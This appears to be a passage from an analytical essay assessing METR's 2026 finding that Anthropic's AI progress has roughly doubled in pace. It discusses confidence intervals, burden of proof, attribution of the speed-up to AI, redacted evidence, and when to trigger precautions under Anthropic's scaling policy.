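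The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Result | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range of estimates under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
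| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers chance error within one way of analysing the data. The range below it shows how much the result changes when the analyst makes different choices. Anthropic could have reduced the second kind of uncertainty by choosing a measure beforehand, but its policy refers only to "aggregate capabilities" and doesn't name an index.

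METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its recent progress look like a bigger change than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own scores may reflect real progress more accurately.

The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. That account is much harder to defend when recent internal models are included. METR dated these models by the day most employees could first use them, as Brinsa explains. METR did not ask to test them itself.

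The opening summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. METR made a narrower claim about well-specified tasks and said the link to wider real-world ability was uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

### Who has to prove what

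An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 contains 2, so it doesn't rule out either that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed or that it hasn't. The estimate is about a third of a standard deviation from the threshold, whereas the 1919 astronomers could choose between two theories of gravity because the predictions were nearly five standard deviations apart. To show that a true rate of 1.9 was below 2, METR would need an interval about six times narrower. If its error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent measurements, that would take nearly 40 times as many.

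The verdict therefore depends on who has to prove their case. Suppose METR's interval keeps the same proportions, with its lower end at 79% of the estimate and its upper end at 147%. Proving that Anthropic has doubled its pace would then require an estimate of about 2.5, which puts the lower end at 2. Proving that it hasn't would require an estimate below about 1.4. An estimate between those two would not prove either claim.

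Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy put more of the burden of proof on the company. The 2023 version built a sixfold safety buffer into its testing so that a model would trigger a response before it became dangerous. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. The 2024 version instead required "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from" the thresholds. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval reaching 2.8 could hardly have met that requirement. Under the July 2026 version, the threshold is met "if we determine" that it is, and Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on the risk assessment.

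Other parts of the July wording allow the threshold to be met sooner. Anthropic needs only to find it "plausible" that AI research caused much of the doubling, which is a lower standard than the one for the rate. It also counts a doubling that it expects, not only one that it observes. In early November, Anthropic told investors in its share offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as quoted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). If Anthropic expected its rate of progress to double next month, the first condition would already be met. The statement is therefore consistent with the policy only if "may" means that Anthropic thought a doubling possible but did not yet expect it.

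### Why the cause is harder to establish than the rate

METR could measure the rate of progress by comparing scores from two periods, but to find the cause it had to estimate what the same researchers would have achieved without AI. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

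If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the earlier rate. AI's share of that increase would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times what it was. The *AI 2027* group used that figure in its November forecast. AI alone doesn't have to double the rate for Anthropic to cross the threshold, because the policy requires only that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling.

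METR has good reason to distrust employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial in 2025, it had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much current models help, but it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

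*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR began a larger trial in August 2025 to update the result, but came to regard its data as unreliable. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If these were the people AI helped most, the trial would underestimate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so it was unclear how much time they had spent on each task. These problems make a trial inside Anthropic look difficult too, since its researchers would have to give up AI on randomly chosen projects.

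Reports from Anthropic's staff differ widely from outside estimates. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more* questions a claim that AI had made employees four times as productive. It quotes an estimate that AI had made their work about 1.55 times as fast, and its writer's guess is similar. More recently, according to Cotra, staff have informally reported a factor of about 12.

Cotra argues that a figure of this size is plausible, because doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. The argument has three steps:

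1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to account for the whole acceleration. In Anthropic's example, yearly growth rises from 9 to 81 while compute still triples, so improvements in methods have to rise from a factor of 3 to a factor of 27. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, methods have to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
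2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the supply of computing power is unchanged, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Easy improvements run out sooner when research moves faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more help. Cotra's rough figure is ten times.

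The answer depends heavily on the second step. Let w be the weight of researchers' work relative to computing power, between 0 and 1. To find better methods three times as fast, researchers have to work faster by a factor of

3^(1/w)

This is 9 if w is 0.5, as Cotra assumes, about 5 if w is 0.7, and about 39 if w is 0.3. The calculation is a good reason not to reject a large figure just because overall progress has only doubled. But it depends on the assumption that AI caused most of the acceleration, so it can't be evidence for that assumption, and its agreement with the staff's 12 does little to confirm either number.

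### What the redactions leave outsiders to check

METR had better evidence about the cause, but the public can't see most of it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose when they depended on withheld material. Its table of what it could not discuss includes estimates of progress in methods and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

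Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If the danger is that AI research moves too fast, publishing techniques that speed it up could increase that danger. The redactions also protect the company's commercial secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

Outsiders can compare the scores of released models and refit METR's trend to the points on its public chart, which include internal models. They can't run the internal models to confirm their scores, or examine why METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. They have to trust METR's judgement, whereas they could repeat the check on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. METR itself says that its assessment requires more trust than would be ideal.

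Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

METR's independence was also incomplete. It controlled its methods and conclusions, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety.

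Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the assessment at all, and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. *Anthropic Risk Report* also credits Anthropic with revealing a lot of alarming information that it did not have to disclose. A second group of evaluators with the same access would be a useful check, since it could judge the cause independently without publishing the techniques. The policy guarantees an outside review only after Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, though a trust that helps govern the company can request one earlier.

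### Has Anthropic crossed it?

Cotra read the assessment and the policy together and concluded that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra took "about twice as fast" to meet the condition on the rate, and METR's judgement about AI's share to be more than enough for the condition on the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.

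The choice of comparison period may weaken this reading. The threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR used the average rate between March 2024 and October 2025. If progress was faster than that average during some earlier stretch, the rate of progress has less than doubled by the policy's standard. METR lists an unusually slow comparison period among the reasons its estimate could be too high. But if AI was already helping a good deal in 2025, it raised the comparison rate, and the true acceleration is larger than METR's estimate.

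Mowshowitz also accepts that progress is now roughly twice as fast, and was surprised mainly that other people were surprised. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thought the assessment mostly confirmed what people inside the companies had been saying.

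The policy's third condition, that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration, is a forecast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" there. The evidence on bottlenecks is redacted, so outsiders are even less able to assess this condition than the other two.

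Cotra's conclusion seems a reasonable reading of the policy, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. METR's word "plausible" fits that evidence better. Anthropic's "may imminently meet" is cautious by comparison, given that the company's private estimate had been just below 2 in August.

### The costs of a false alarm and of waiting

Someone still has to decide what to do before the measurement improves. Let p be the chance that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, C the cost of taking a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary, and L the harm that the precaution would prevent if the alarm is right. Acting has the lower expected cost when

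p > C / (C + L)

METR's interval gives a rough value for the part of p that concerns the rate. Treating the interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives about a 40% chance that the rate of progress has at least doubled if the curve is centred on 1.9, and about 55% if it is fitted to the interval's two ends. These figures are only a guide because they leave out the disagreement between ways of analysing the data.

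An outside review is cheap, and if the harm it would prevent is ten times its cost, it is worth doing whenever p is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. METR's evidence easily puts p above that threshold. If a long pause would do as much harm when unnecessary as it would prevent when needed, p has to exceed 50%, and the same evidence leaves the decision close. People can agree on the measurement and still disagree about what to do because they put different values on C and L.

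Anthropic argues in its policy against pausing alone. If one developer stopped while others carried on, it writes, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. The pause would then have large downsides and prevent little harm. The argument is much weaker against precautions that don't slow the company down, such as better logs or a second evaluator. False alarms may also lead people to take the next warning less seriously.

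Waiting is also risky if progress has doubled in speed, because each year spent gathering data would contain two years of progress at the old pace. METR's judgement that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold became public on 5 November, 16 weeks later. At double speed, those weeks would contain about 32 weeks of progress at the old pace. Brinsa points out that the time between an advance inside a company and its disclosure is also the time in which anyone could oversee it.

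A single threshold is a poor fit for precautions that differ so much in how demanding they are. Anthropic's policy suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding precautions. For example, the company could commit to an outside review once its central estimate passed 1.5, and to stronger measures once the lower end of the interval also passed 1.5. The first rule would have applied by August, based on Anthropic's private estimate.
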